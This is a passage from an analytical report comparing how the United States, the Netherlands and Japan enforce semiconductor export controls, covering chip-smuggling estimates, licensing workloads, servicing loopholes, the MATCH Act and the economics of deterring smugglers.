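Lack of knowledge explains only part of the case, which involved a badly written rule and poor technical work. METI officials knew the rule's weaknesses, the employees knew where the machines stayed cool, and some officers opposed the arrests. Hiring an engineer would not have helped if the people in charge had ignored the engineer too.

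The same weakness can let guilty exporters go, because police who can't work out what a machine does may just as easily accept a false classification. A three-year investigation also takes officers away from other leads.

### What the ministry and the police changed

Within a week of the judgment, the trade minister promised a clearer rule. Since 15 November 2025, the ordinance has used the ordinary Japanese word for disinfection, *shōdoku*, and counted only chemical methods, according to METI's *外為法関連の制度改正について* (2025). The police and prosecutors published reviews in August 2025, apologised and disciplined some of those involved. They also promised to work more closely with METI on interpreting the law. CISTEC's *大川原化工機事件に係る東京高裁判決を踏まえた警察庁及び最高検察庁の報告書について* (2025) summarises the reviews.

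Closer contact between the police and METI may not be enough, because they were already in frequent contact. The police held the 13 meetings and had also been sending staff to work in METI's trade control division for two years at a time. If METI had been required to give written reasons before any arrest, it would have had to explain how it answered its own officials' doubts.

Industry had asked for a more thorough change. In 2023 and 2024 a committee of CISTEC members proposed controlling only machines "designed to be" sterilised or disinfected, rather than all machines "capable of" it. An exporter can show what it designed a machine to do, but it can't safely prove that its dryer fails to kill anthrax or plague. CISTEC's *大川原化工機事件に係る国家賠償請求訴訟の東京高裁判決（確定）の法解釈部分についての解説* (2025), its commentary on the judgment, compares this to being told to prove a negative.

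The case may also have made exporters more careful about whom they consult. According to the judgment, police first suspected the company after making inquiries at CISTEC. The foundation says it took no part in the investigation, and that the advisers whom the court papers describe as its staff are outside experts who do not work under its direction. Even so, manufacturers now have a reason not to seek advice when they are unsure how to classify a product.

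Disputes over chipmaking equipment could be harder to settle. The judges determined the meaning of *sakkin* from the Australia Group's text. Japan drew up its 2023 chipmaking list without a comparable international agreement, so a court would have little guidance beyond METI's own wording.

### Few known cases involving chips

Japan has no well-known prosecution for illegally exporting advanced chips or chipmaking equipment to China, but a recent case in Taiwan involves Japan. Of the servers with Nvidia's B300 chips in the August 2026 indictment, 74 reached China, eight of them through Japan and Hong Kong, according to *台湾、AIサーバー不正輸出事件でNVIDIA・Supermicroの関係者含む9人起訴* (三村 2026), a report on a Japanese security news site. A server bound for Japan probably attracts less suspicion than one bound for Malaysia. METI's new measures against detours cover Japanese goods that pass through trusted countries,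 whereas in this case Japan was the trusted country that the servers passed through.

Smuggling of Japanese chipmaking equipment may be rare. As with ASML's machines, it would be hard to deceive the manufacturer of a large tool about who is buying it. The argument is weaker for parts and second-hand tools.

Breaches could also be happening without reaching court, since METI closes most cases with an explanation and a promise. If an equipment maker misclassified a tool and reported the mistake, the public might never learn of it.

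The police may also have become more cautious. Prosecutors dropped the Ohkawara charges two years before the chipmaking controls took effect, so those controls have been in force only during the lawsuit or its aftermath. An officer who proposes an arrest over the technical specifications of a deposition machine will have to persuade superiors who remember the case. This caution may be appropriate if it leads to better tests, but it would seriously weaken enforcement if it stopped investigations from starting.

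METI could narrow the explanations by publishing how many suspected breaches involve chipmaking equipment and how many of those it refers to the police. Many referrals and few charges would suggest that police and prosecutors are cautious or that the evidence is weak. If METI referred almost none, the explanation would lie in the ministry's inspections or in a lack of smuggling.

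## The three systems compared, and the gaps between them

BIS decides about thirteen times as many licence applications a year as the Dutch authorities, but the Dutch, Japanese and American agencies do such different work that size is a weak indicator of how well each copes. In the table, "unknown" means there is no reliable figure.

| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agency | BIS | CDIU, with the foreign ministry | METI |
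| Controlled chip goods | AI chips, chipmaking equipment, some remote computing | Chipmaking equipment, above all lithography | Equipment for most stages of chipmaking |
| Main exporters | Nvidia and AMD, three large toolmakers, many server builders and resellers | ASML | Several, led by Tokyo Electron |
| Staff | About 430 (spring 2026) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Applications a year | About 30,500 (2025) | About 2,370 (2024) | Unknown |
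| Time to decide | 62 days on average; 90-day limit | Eight-week limit, which officials can extend; average unknown | Unknown |
| Officers abroad who inspect buyers | 25, some perhaps not yet in post | None known | None known |
| Power over re-exports | Controls follow the goods and cover some foreign-made products | Mainly through licence conditions | Mainly through licence conditions |
| Access to intelligence | Reports from US agencies that agree to share them | Joint unit of two intelligence services | Police security bureaus; METI's own access unknown |
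| Longest prison term | 20 years | 6 years | 7 years, or 10 for goods linked to weapons of mass destruction |
| Known chip cases | Six smuggling investigations with 17 defendants since 2025 | One conviction, over files sent to Russia | None |

### Two ratios

If BIS replaced none of the licensing staff it lost, about 178 people handled 30,500 applications in 2025, or 171 each, compared with 174 each in fiscal 2023. By this measure the workload hardly changed, yet the average wait rose from 38 days to 62. Applications per employee doesn't account for how hard the applications were, how experienced the remaining staff are or how long cases sat with the bureau's leaders.

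The Dutch figures would be even harder to compare, because one licence can cover a single parcel or a year of ASML's deliveries. In 2024 the Netherlands granted 611 individual dual-use licences, worth about €0.6 million each on average, and 186 global licences, worth about €176 million each on average. At those averages, an officer who handles ten global licences a year covers about six times as much trade as one who handles 500 individual licences.

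End-use checks per application give a different picture. BIS completed 1,840 checks in fiscal 2025, or about 6 for every 100 applications. As far as anyone knows, the Dutch and Japanese governments inspect no foreign chip factories, which would make their ratios zero. But ASML's engineers regularly visit the machines it has sold, while Nvidia has no comparable reason to visit most of its customers' servers. The American ratio also includes some checks on goods that needed no licence, so those checks have no matching application.

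### Large machines and small chips

ASML sells immersion lithography machines for close to $90 million each, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*, so $1 billion would buy about 11. At the price in one of the Earthmade orders, the same money would buy about 3,600 AI servers containing nearly 29,000 chips, and the buyer could resell them in any quantity to anyone with a data centre.

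The Dutch government mostly needs a few lithography specialists, while Japan needs experts on a wider range of machines. The United States needs such experts too, because it has three large toolmakers, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. It also needs analysts, agents and inspectors who can track chips abroad. A Dutch office a tenth the size of BIS could have enough staff for new machines, but BIS could still lose track of many chips even if it doubled in size.

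This advantage disappears once a machine needs repairs or a Chinese company starts building its own. Spare parts are small, many firms make them, and a trader can pass them on as easily as chips.

### What a blacklisted factory can still buy

In October 2025 the US House Select Committee on the CCP published *Selling the Forges of the Future*, the results of an eleven-month inquiry into chipmaking equipment. The committee obtained sales data from ASML, Tokyo Electron and the three American toolmakers, five companies that together have 80 to 85 percent of the world market. China spent $38 billion with them in 2024, which was 66 percent more than in 2022 and made up 39 percent of their combined revenue. The committee did not look for illegal sales and accused no company of breaking the law.

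Most of what it found comes from differences between national rules. The table gives a simplified comparison of those rules as they apply to a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips and is on the Entity List.

| What the factory wants | From an American company | From a Dutch or Japanese company |
|---|---|---|
| The most advanced equipment | US licence needed | Licence needed from the company's own government |
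| Less advanced equipment | US licence needed | Licence needed only for listed models |
| Parts | US licence needed | Licence needed only for listed parts |
| Servicing of installed machines | US licence needed | Generally allowed |

The United States could apply its own rules to Dutch and Japanese equipment, but it exempts both countries. In 2024 the three American companies sold $786 million of equipment to Chinese firms that were already on one of three US government blacklists. Tokyo Electron sold $1.23 billion to such firms and ASML $2.98 billion. (Only one of the lists, the Entity List, restricts exports.)

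American sales to blacklisted firms fell by 56 percent between 2022 and 2024, or about $1 billion, while Dutch and Japanese sales more than tripled, rising by at least $2.8 billion. Even if the Dutch and Japanese companies picked up every lost American order, that would explain only about a third of their growth. ASML has no American rival in lithography, so the replacement must have come mainly from Tokyo Electron, which competes with all three American toolmakers. Some of the growth also came from Washington blacklisting companies that were already customers. The source of the growth matters less for the purpose of the controls, since the factories got their equipment either way.

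American policy was also looser than these comparisons suggest. Between 2021 and 2024, two of the toolmakers applied for 262 licences to supply SMIC or its affiliates. BIS approved 149, denied 27, and had either returned the rest or not yet decided on them. Its 2020 policy for SMIC included a presumption of denial only for equipment uniquely necessary for the most advanced chips.

### An older lithography machine

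ASML's sales show how buyers respond when two governments' export controls differ. In late 2023 the Dutch government restricted exports of ASML's three best immersion machines to all of China. The United States required a licence for the older NXT:1980i only if it was going to certain advanced factories. Chinese orders for the 1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while orders for two of the three better models fell to zero. Buyers said the 1980i machines were for factories making ordinary chips, but SMIC can use them to make advanced chips, though less efficiently. In 2024, 70 percent of the immersion machines ASML sold went to China, up from 26 percent in 2022.

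The Dutch government took over licensing of the 1980i in September 2024. That closed the gap between the rules, but Dutch officials still have to decide which sales to allow. Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026) reports that John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee, complained to the State Department in April 2026 that ASML planned to start shipping more lithography machines to China that autumn.

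*The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres 2026) proposes controlling lithography machines by what they can produce rather than by what the buyer declares, with a presumption of denial for all of China. Such a rule would need fewer officials to enforce. A licensing officer can read a machine's model number from an order form, but finding out which factory building it will go into, and what that factory will make in three years, takes intelligence or inspections. The rule would hurt ASML and the Chinese factories that really do make ordinary chips.

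### Parts and servicing

Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce Department official, says in KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* that Chinese toolmakers on the Entity List can't buy American parts but can replace many of them with European and Japanese ones. Naura, one of the largest of these toolmakers, had revenue of 6 billion yuan in 2020 and 27 billion in the first nine months of 2025. Alex Rubin, a former CIA analyst, compares the industry to China's C919 airliner, which Chinese workers assemble from many Western components.

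McGuire (2025) told Congress that controls should cover components as well as finished machines. Some components would be easy to control, such as the lenses and mirrors for which ASML depends on a single German company, Zeiss, because nobody in China makes optics of that quality. Ordinary pumps and valves would be harder, because officials in several countries would have to watch thousands of shipments that look like any other industrial trade.

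The most important gap is probably in servicing. American companies and citizens need a licence to maintain machines in China's advanced chip factories. The Netherlands and Japan let their companies service even machines they would no longer allow them to sell there, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. CNAS, a Washington think tank, reports that experts think China would struggle to keep its lithography machines running without this servicing (CNAS, 2026).

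ASML also asked BIS for licences to send items from the United States to its repair subsidiaries in China and to two factories that the House committee links to Huawei. BIS had granted none of them when the committee saw the records. ASML could still supply the factories from the Netherlands, so the American delay may only have changed where the parts were shipped from.

### Purchases in 2025 and 2026

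China imported a record $51.1 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2025, 4 percent more than in 2024, and the American share fell from 23 percent in 2016 to 9 percent, according to Silverado's *China's Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment (SME) Imports Hit Record Levels in 2025* (2026). That share understates China's reliance on American toolmakers, because customs figures record where a machine was shipped from, and American companies now build many of theirs in Singapore and Malaysia. KrASIA, republishing a Nikkei Asia analysis, puts three American toolmakers' revenue from China at nearly $19 billion in fiscal 2025. That is equal to more than a third of China's equipment imports, though it includes services and covers slightly different months.

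US rules have covered equipment from Malaysia since December 2024, but BIS gets no export declaration for it.

Chinese imports in April 2026 were 7 percent lower than a year earlier, according to SemiAnalysis' *ChipBook May 26 Edition 1* (2026). China provided 29 percent of ASML's revenue in 2025. Its share of the company's system sales fell from 19 percent in the first quarter of 2026 to 14 percent in the second (TrendForce). Tokyo Electron earned more than 40 percent of its revenue from China in fiscal 2025 and expected about 35 percent the following year (Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped*).

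SemiAnalysis links the decline in imports to slower expansion by Chinese factories, so better enforcement may not be the reason. China's share of ASML's sales also falls when other customers buy more, and South Korea's imports of lithography equipment in April were almost four times their level a year earlier.

### Who still talks to whom

When one government refuses an export, the others need to know. If Dutch officials turn down a lithography machine because intelligence connects the factory to the Chinese army, Japan's METI has good reason to look again at the same factory's orders for etching machines. But Japan and the United States do not take part in the EU's database of refusals.

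All three countries belong to the four international groups through which members coordinate export controls and exchange information: the Wassenaar Arrangement, the Australia Group, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime. But because Russia belongs to Wassenaar, the chip controls have come mostly from private talks between governments. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* describes Dutch and Japanese restrictions on toolmakers as often discreet, because both governments want to limit Chinese retaliation. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much information the three share.

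In July 2026 Warren, an opposition senator, asked the Commerce Department whether BIS still sends people to the four groups and whether its staff may hold routine discussions with important trading partners. Her questions don't prove that either has stopped, but Bloomberg's sources had said in April that the BIS office for working with allied governments was empty.

If BIS has stopped attending, lack of staff would be a weak excuse. Assuming each group needs two experts for four weeks a year, including preparation, covering all four groups would take 32 weeks of work, less than one full-time job. Finding people with the knowledge and personal contacts of those who left would be harder.

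Senior officials still talk to one another. BIS reports that it worked with the US Trade Representative to put commitments on export controls and joint enforcement into trade agreements with several unnamed countries. It also admits that allied controls on equipment and components still differ from American ones. In July 2026 the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains, despite its objections to American pressure over ASML (Tom's Hardware, *US secures Netherlands for Pax Silica alliance*).

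Even when ministers have reached agreements, the people who handle cases need regular contact with each other. A Dutch licensing officer with a question about a Chinese buyer needs to know whom to call, and that person must be allowed to answer. Before its 2026 expansion, BIS had officers in ten cities, none of them in the Netherlands or Japan.

### The MATCH Act

Members of both parties in Congress want to push allies to match US controls on chipmaking equipment. The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), short for Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware, would give allies 150 days to do so. If they could not show progress by then, the Commerce Department would have to apply US rules directly to their companies' products, according to the office of Senator Kim, one of the sponsors. The bill covers servicing as well as sales. ChinaTalk points out that a future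 president could not lift the controls without Congress.

The last round of alignment took much longer than the 150 days set in the bill. Japan's equipment controls took effect 289 days after the American rules of October 2022, and the Dutch controls took effect after 329 days. The bill calls only for progress within the deadline, but the Netherlands and Japan would first have to agree to a policy that the Dutch government rejects.

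The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that "the Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it" (Xinhua, *Roundup*, 2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the US bill "extremely unwise" (People's Daily, *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction*, 2026). Both outlets are Chinese state media, which have an interest in a quarrel between the allies, but the Dutch government also told Politico, a Western outlet, that the bill's reach was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026).

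Tokyo seems to have protested much less in public, although Tokyo Electron earns a larger share of its revenue in China than ASML does. Japan has a recent reason to be careful, because new Chinese measures will limit its exports of a chipmaking chemical. It objected to them in September 2026 (ABC News' *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports* (2026)).

The sponsors argue that American companies shouldn't lose business to allies who follow looser rules. A counterargument is that broad controls speed up Chinese efforts to do without foreign equipment. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* finds that such controls have already led Chinese factories to design out American machines. Rules shared with allies would stop those factories from turning to Japan, but would give them more reason to buy Chinese machines. The Next Web reports that the bank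 UBS expects China to mass-produce immersion machines within two to five years. If so, the three governments have limited time to use their control over ASML's machines.

Lawmakers attached the bill and the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, and much of the technology industry opposes both (Senator Banks's office, 2026). By 8 December the bill's prospects had weakened. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, said it was too broad and might have to wait until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). Sjoerdsma was travelling to Washington to argue against it, and the EU's trade commissioner had said that allies should agree on controls through consultation.

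If the bill became law, BIS would have 150 days to judge whether Dutch and Japanese rules matched its own, and would need staff who know both systems. Enforcing American rules on ASML and Tokyo Electron might take few agents at first, because both companies have American customers and use American components, and neither could do without them. But the records of what their engineers repair in China are in Veldhoven and Tokyo. BIS would need the Dutch and Japanese governments' help to check those records, just after overruling their export policies.

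## Judging whether enforcement works

Congress is considering whether to give BIS hundreds more staff and have it police several foreign toolmakers, but it has no reliable measure of how well the agency enforces its existing rules. BIS reports cases, fines and seizures, but all three can rise either because enforcement has improved or because smuggling has increased.

### Why the official counts mislead

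The number of cases depends on two quantities that outsiders can't observe:

cases = smuggling operations × share that the government catches

The table starts from the six chip investigations that have led to charges and assumes that the government catches a tenth of smugglers.

| Case | Operations | Share caught | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 60 | 10% | 6 |
| Smuggling doubles | 120 | 10% | 12 |
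| Detection doubles | 60 | 20% | 12 |
| Detection doubles and scares off two-thirds of smugglers | 20 | 20% | 4 |

In the last row the government is doing much better than at the start, and it has fewer cases to announce.

Fines vary even more, because a few large companies pay most of the money. The eighteen-fold rise that the Commerce and Justice departments advertise evidently starts from 2024, when penalties totaled only $16 million by Kessler's figures. Measured from 2023, the year of the Seagate fine, the rise would almost disappear.

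Policy changes can also affect the figures. Under the Biden administration, BIS changed how it treats companies that report their own violations. In the next 18 months, it received nearly 70 percent more significant disclosures than in the 18 months before the change, according to *New Era for Export Enforcement Likely to Endure, Official Says*. Violations probably did not increase by the same amount.

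Seizures have the same problem. Malaysia began requiring permits for shipments of American AI chips in 2025, which gave its customs officers a new reason to stop them. In June 2026 they seized 72 servers worth about $13 million, declared as "computer components" (The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026), which gives the value in Singapore dollars). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports another falsely declared shipment that October. We can't tell from these reports whether customs caught two shipments out of ten or two out of a thousand.

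### Estimates of smuggled chips

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated how many AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024. It extrapolated from known cases with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain number and records the spread of results. It modelled two routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers in third countries and send them on. In the other, genuine cloud companies set up as fronts buy large volumes directly from server builders and divert a portion.

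The estimates ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand smuggled chips, with a median of about 140,000. These chips' estimated share of the computing power for AI training that China acquired that year ranged from 1 to 40 percent, and was about 10 percent at the median. As a rough check, the researchers found 132 offers of controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' stated stocks implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, but the researchers call these data patchy and probably unreliable.

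Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the world's AI computing power, published a newer estimate in *Diversion and resale* (2026). The paper counts in H100-equivalents, so a chip that performs twice as many 8-bit operations a second as an H100 counts as two. It estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

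Epoch AI reached this figure by blending two calculations. For the first, it listed the diversion cases alleged by prosecutors and journalists, discounted them for error and for chips that may never have reached China, and scaled up the rest to allow for undetected smuggling. The median was about 530,000. For the second, it estimated resales by multiplying the number of dealers in China (38 to 150 in 2024) by the chips each sells in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then added chips that buyers import without a dealer, for a total of about 700,000.

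ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* is a third estimate. The table uses Epoch AI's comparison of all three.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

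The estimates from CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI are closer to one another than the evidence justifies, because they share assumptions. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took most of its numbers on Chinese dealers from CNAS.

The weakest input to the smuggling estimate is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI uses a median of 25 percent, influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud rather than on chips. Its estimate of 530,000 diverted H100-equivalents therefore implies about 130,000 in credible known cases. The same known cases would imply a total of about 1.3 million if investigators and journalists had found 10 percent of the smuggling, and about 165,000 if they had found 80 percent.

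Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, also make up nearly nine-tenths of the alleged volume. Sales in the Super Micro case totaled $2.5 billion, but prosecutors explicitly say only that $510 million worth of servers reached China. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia could account for about 86,000 at its sites. Nobody has been charged over the missing 50,000, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none went to China.

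At about $17,700 per H100-equivalent, the price in the Super Micro case, Epoch AI's median estimate is worth nearly $12 billion, with a range of $5 billion to $28 billion. Prosecutors have charged six cases totaling about $3 billion, a quarter of the median. This only weakly confirms the estimate, because Epoch AI assumed a detection rate of a quarter and some of the $3 billion in goods never reached China.

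### Evidence that doesn't depend on catching anyone

Customs statistics provide a partly independent check on enforcement. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling could explain the gap, because smugglers have to deceive Malaysian customs but have little reason to deceive Chinese customs, since selling these chips is legal in China. Some of the gap could be innocent, for example if Malaysia recorded servers that passed through Hong Kong as exports to Hong Kong. If the whole gap was smuggling and it continued at the same rate, the two Malaysian seizures in 2026 stopped about six days' worth of smuggled servers.

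C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from trade and company records, instead traced 50 individual shipments, worth $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought in about six months. These amounts are tiny beside $3 billion, but C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents, so it would miss those that careful smugglers left unnamed.

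The models that Chinese companies publish also contain evidence. A developer begins training by filling a model with random numbers. Their pattern depends partly on how many cores the chip has, and traces of it survive training. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (November 2026) searched for the starting values and chip layouts that would reproduce these traces. Six models released since April 2026 by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100 and H200. The method was also right for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

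This is strong evidence that the companies used Blackwell chips, but it doesn't show where the chips were. A Chinese company could generally rent them in Malaysia without breaking American rules until November 2026, so the same evidence could exist even if the shipping rules had been perfectly enforced.

Enforcement that limits China's total computing power may still fail to prevent a particular advanced model. Unemployment Labs estimates that the five training runs it examined needed about 6,600 to 9,250 Blackwell chips in total, or roughly 20,000 H100-equivalents. If the government had stopped nine-tenths of the smuggling in Epoch AI's median estimate, the remaining 66,000 H100-equivalents would still have been enough for all five. Stopping that much smuggling would nevertheless hurt the companies badly, because they need many more chips for experiments and for serving customers.

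### When smuggling pays

Suppose a smuggler buys $1 million of servers and sells them in China for $1.2 million, a margin of 20 percent. The maximum administrative penalty is usually twice the value of the transaction, or $2 million here. On average, smuggling pays until the expected fine equals the gain:

break-even chance of a penalty = gain ÷ penalty = 0.2 ÷ 2 = 10 percent

Real margins are often higher. Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price. In one reported deal, chips with a maker's price of about $180 million sold for $230 million, a margin of 28 percent before the smuggler's costs. The table gives results under different assumptions. Its prison figures assume that the smuggler would pay $3 million to avoid the sentence.

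| Case | Gain | Loss if penalised | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $0.2 million | $2 million | 10% |
| 28 percent margin | $0.28 million | $2 million | 14% |
| 50 percent margin | $0.5 million | $2 million | 25% |
| 100 percent margin | $1 million | $2 million | 50% |
| Fine comes three years later, and the smuggler discounts the future by 20 percent a year | $0.2 million | $1.16 million | 17% |
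| Fine and prison | $0.2 million | $5 million | 4% |
| Prison, but BIS can't collect the fine | $0.2 million | $3 million | 7% |
| The same, with $10 million of servers | $2 million | $3 million | 67% |
| Smuggler abroad, and BIS collects a tenth of the fine | $0.2 million | $0.2 million | 100% |

Prison deters small-scale smugglers well, even those with no assets. It deters large-scale smugglers less, unless judges lengthen sentences as the value of the goods rises. Brokers abroad whom American agents can't arrest face too little chance of a penalty to be deterred. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) notes that pending bills could raise fines further, but larger fines won't deter shell companies that would never pay them.

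If a smuggler makes ten identical sales and one discovery exposes all of them, the break-even chance of discovery is still 10 percent for the whole series, but only about 1 percent for each sale. Long-running sellers inside the United States are therefore much easier to deter than the starting case suggests.

Epoch AI's 25 percent can't be compared directly with these thresholds because it is a rate of detection, including detection by journalists. Many of the people in Epoch AI's list of cases have never been charged, so the chance of a penalty must be lower. That chance may still be high enough to deter an American distributor with a 20 percent margin, but probably not a seller earning the margins reported in China.

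### What holds enforcement back

People who think BIS is too small compare its resources with its opponents'. CNAS calculated that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases, and put BIS's enforcement budget at $55 million. Kessler's figure for 2026 is $122 million, still less than the smugglers' profit. He also told Congress that his enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger", although the 2027 request would only slightly more than double its positions. One reply is that BIS has not filled the posts it already has, and that more agents would achieve little if their cases stop for other reasons.

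The Commerce and Justice departments give a more favorable account of enforcement, with seventeen defendants charged and record penalties. Kessler also cites a $95 million penalty against Cadence, which makes chip design software, and a $36 million settlement with Bosch, a German engineering company. But he asks for far more agents, so he doesn't claim that the current staff is adequate.

Epoch AI also estimates that smuggling tripled, from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. The increase counts against the departments' claims but doesn't refute them. The United States restricted the H20 in April 2025, which gave Chinese buyers a new reason to turn to smugglers, and most of the charges came too late to deter anyone that year. Epoch AI thinks the recent arrests may reduce smuggling, but its estimate stops at the end of 2025.

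Other critics blame the leaders. CBS News reports that investigators turned to the FBI as chip cases stalled inside the Commerce Department. The long gap in Entity List additions is stronger evidence, because it doesn't depend on knowing why any one investigation slowed. Commerce could have ended that gap by publishing names already approved. Commerce says it followed the rules in the Megaspeed case, and most of the accusers are anonymous. In the leaders' defense, they were also in charge when agents brought the six smuggling cases.

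Leadership can't be the whole explanation, since the long delays in classifying products began before the current leaders arrived. The two causes also overlap, because the White House's decision to withhold part of the bureau's 2025 budget was a political choice that reduced capacity.

How well the controls are enforced matters little if the controls themselves are a mistake. Dyos (2025) reports in *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips* that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls "a failure" because they had pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chips faster. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent. Wessner (2026) is less critical in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, arguing that controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership without investment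 at home.

Huang has an interest in selling more chips, and the figures so far don't support his argument. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that only about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China, including Chinese-made chips. Buyers who pay up to twice the maker's price for a smuggled Nvidia chip evidently don't think the Chinese ones are good enough. Wessner's point is harder to answer, but it doesn't make enforcement useless, because the length of the delay depends partly on how many chips get through. If the policy is wrong, it is better to change the rule than to enforce it badly, which costs Nvidia legal sales and lets smugglers profit.

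### Punishing firms or guiding them

CSIS describes penalties rising while government training and outreach slow. *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (Timura and Toussaint, 2026) describes many BIS activities pausing or slowing over the previous year. Powers argues that this adds to the compliance burden and proposes ways to keep it manageable. The burden falls on firms that want to obey the rules, because smugglers don't run compliance programs. Small companies probably feel it most, since they need to understand the same rules as Nvidia with far fewer lawyers.

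Kessler argues for putting enforcement first because too many companies used to treat violations as a normal expense. News of a large fine reaches every compliance department in the industry at no cost to BIS. This approach makes sense for a company that knows the rule and gambles on not being caught. It works less well on one like Applied Materials, whose staff thought they were following the law. Still, a $252 million penalty presumably persuades other companies to check their legal reasoning.

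BIS's previous leaders tried both to guide companies and to punish violations. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Enforcement, Compliance, Regulatory Efforts Reflect Expanded Role for BIS* quotes them as saying that "effective compliance is the first component of effective enforcement". They told exporters that traditional customer checks were no longer enough, and published advice for freight forwarders, the companies that arrange shipping. BIS also reached record numbers of convictions and temporary denial orders in 2023, so guidance and punishment can evidently grow together. Matthew Axelrod, the former enforcement chief and one of those leaders, still argues that the government has to teach companies the rules as well as enforce them (Kharon).

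Fines alone also do little to make companies report their own mistakes. A company gains by disclosing a violation only if

penalty after disclosure < chance of discovery × full penalty

If disclosing a violation halves the penalty, disclosure lowers a company's expected fine only when the chance of discovery is above 50 percent. Doubling every fine doesn't change that threshold, because the fines with and without disclosure both double. A higher chance of discovery or a larger discount makes disclosure more attractive, but companies have to know about the discount. Managers also think about their reputation, so some will disclose even when it doesn't lower the expected fine.

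BIS has a legitimate reason to keep its distance from companies, because they use friendly contacts to lobby for their own licences. Public seminars and written guidance mostly avoid that problem, and they are cheap. Ten outreach officials would cost about $3 million a year at the rate BIS budgets for engineers, or about 2 percent of the cost of the 290 agents it wants. None of the main items in its 2027 request is for outreach.
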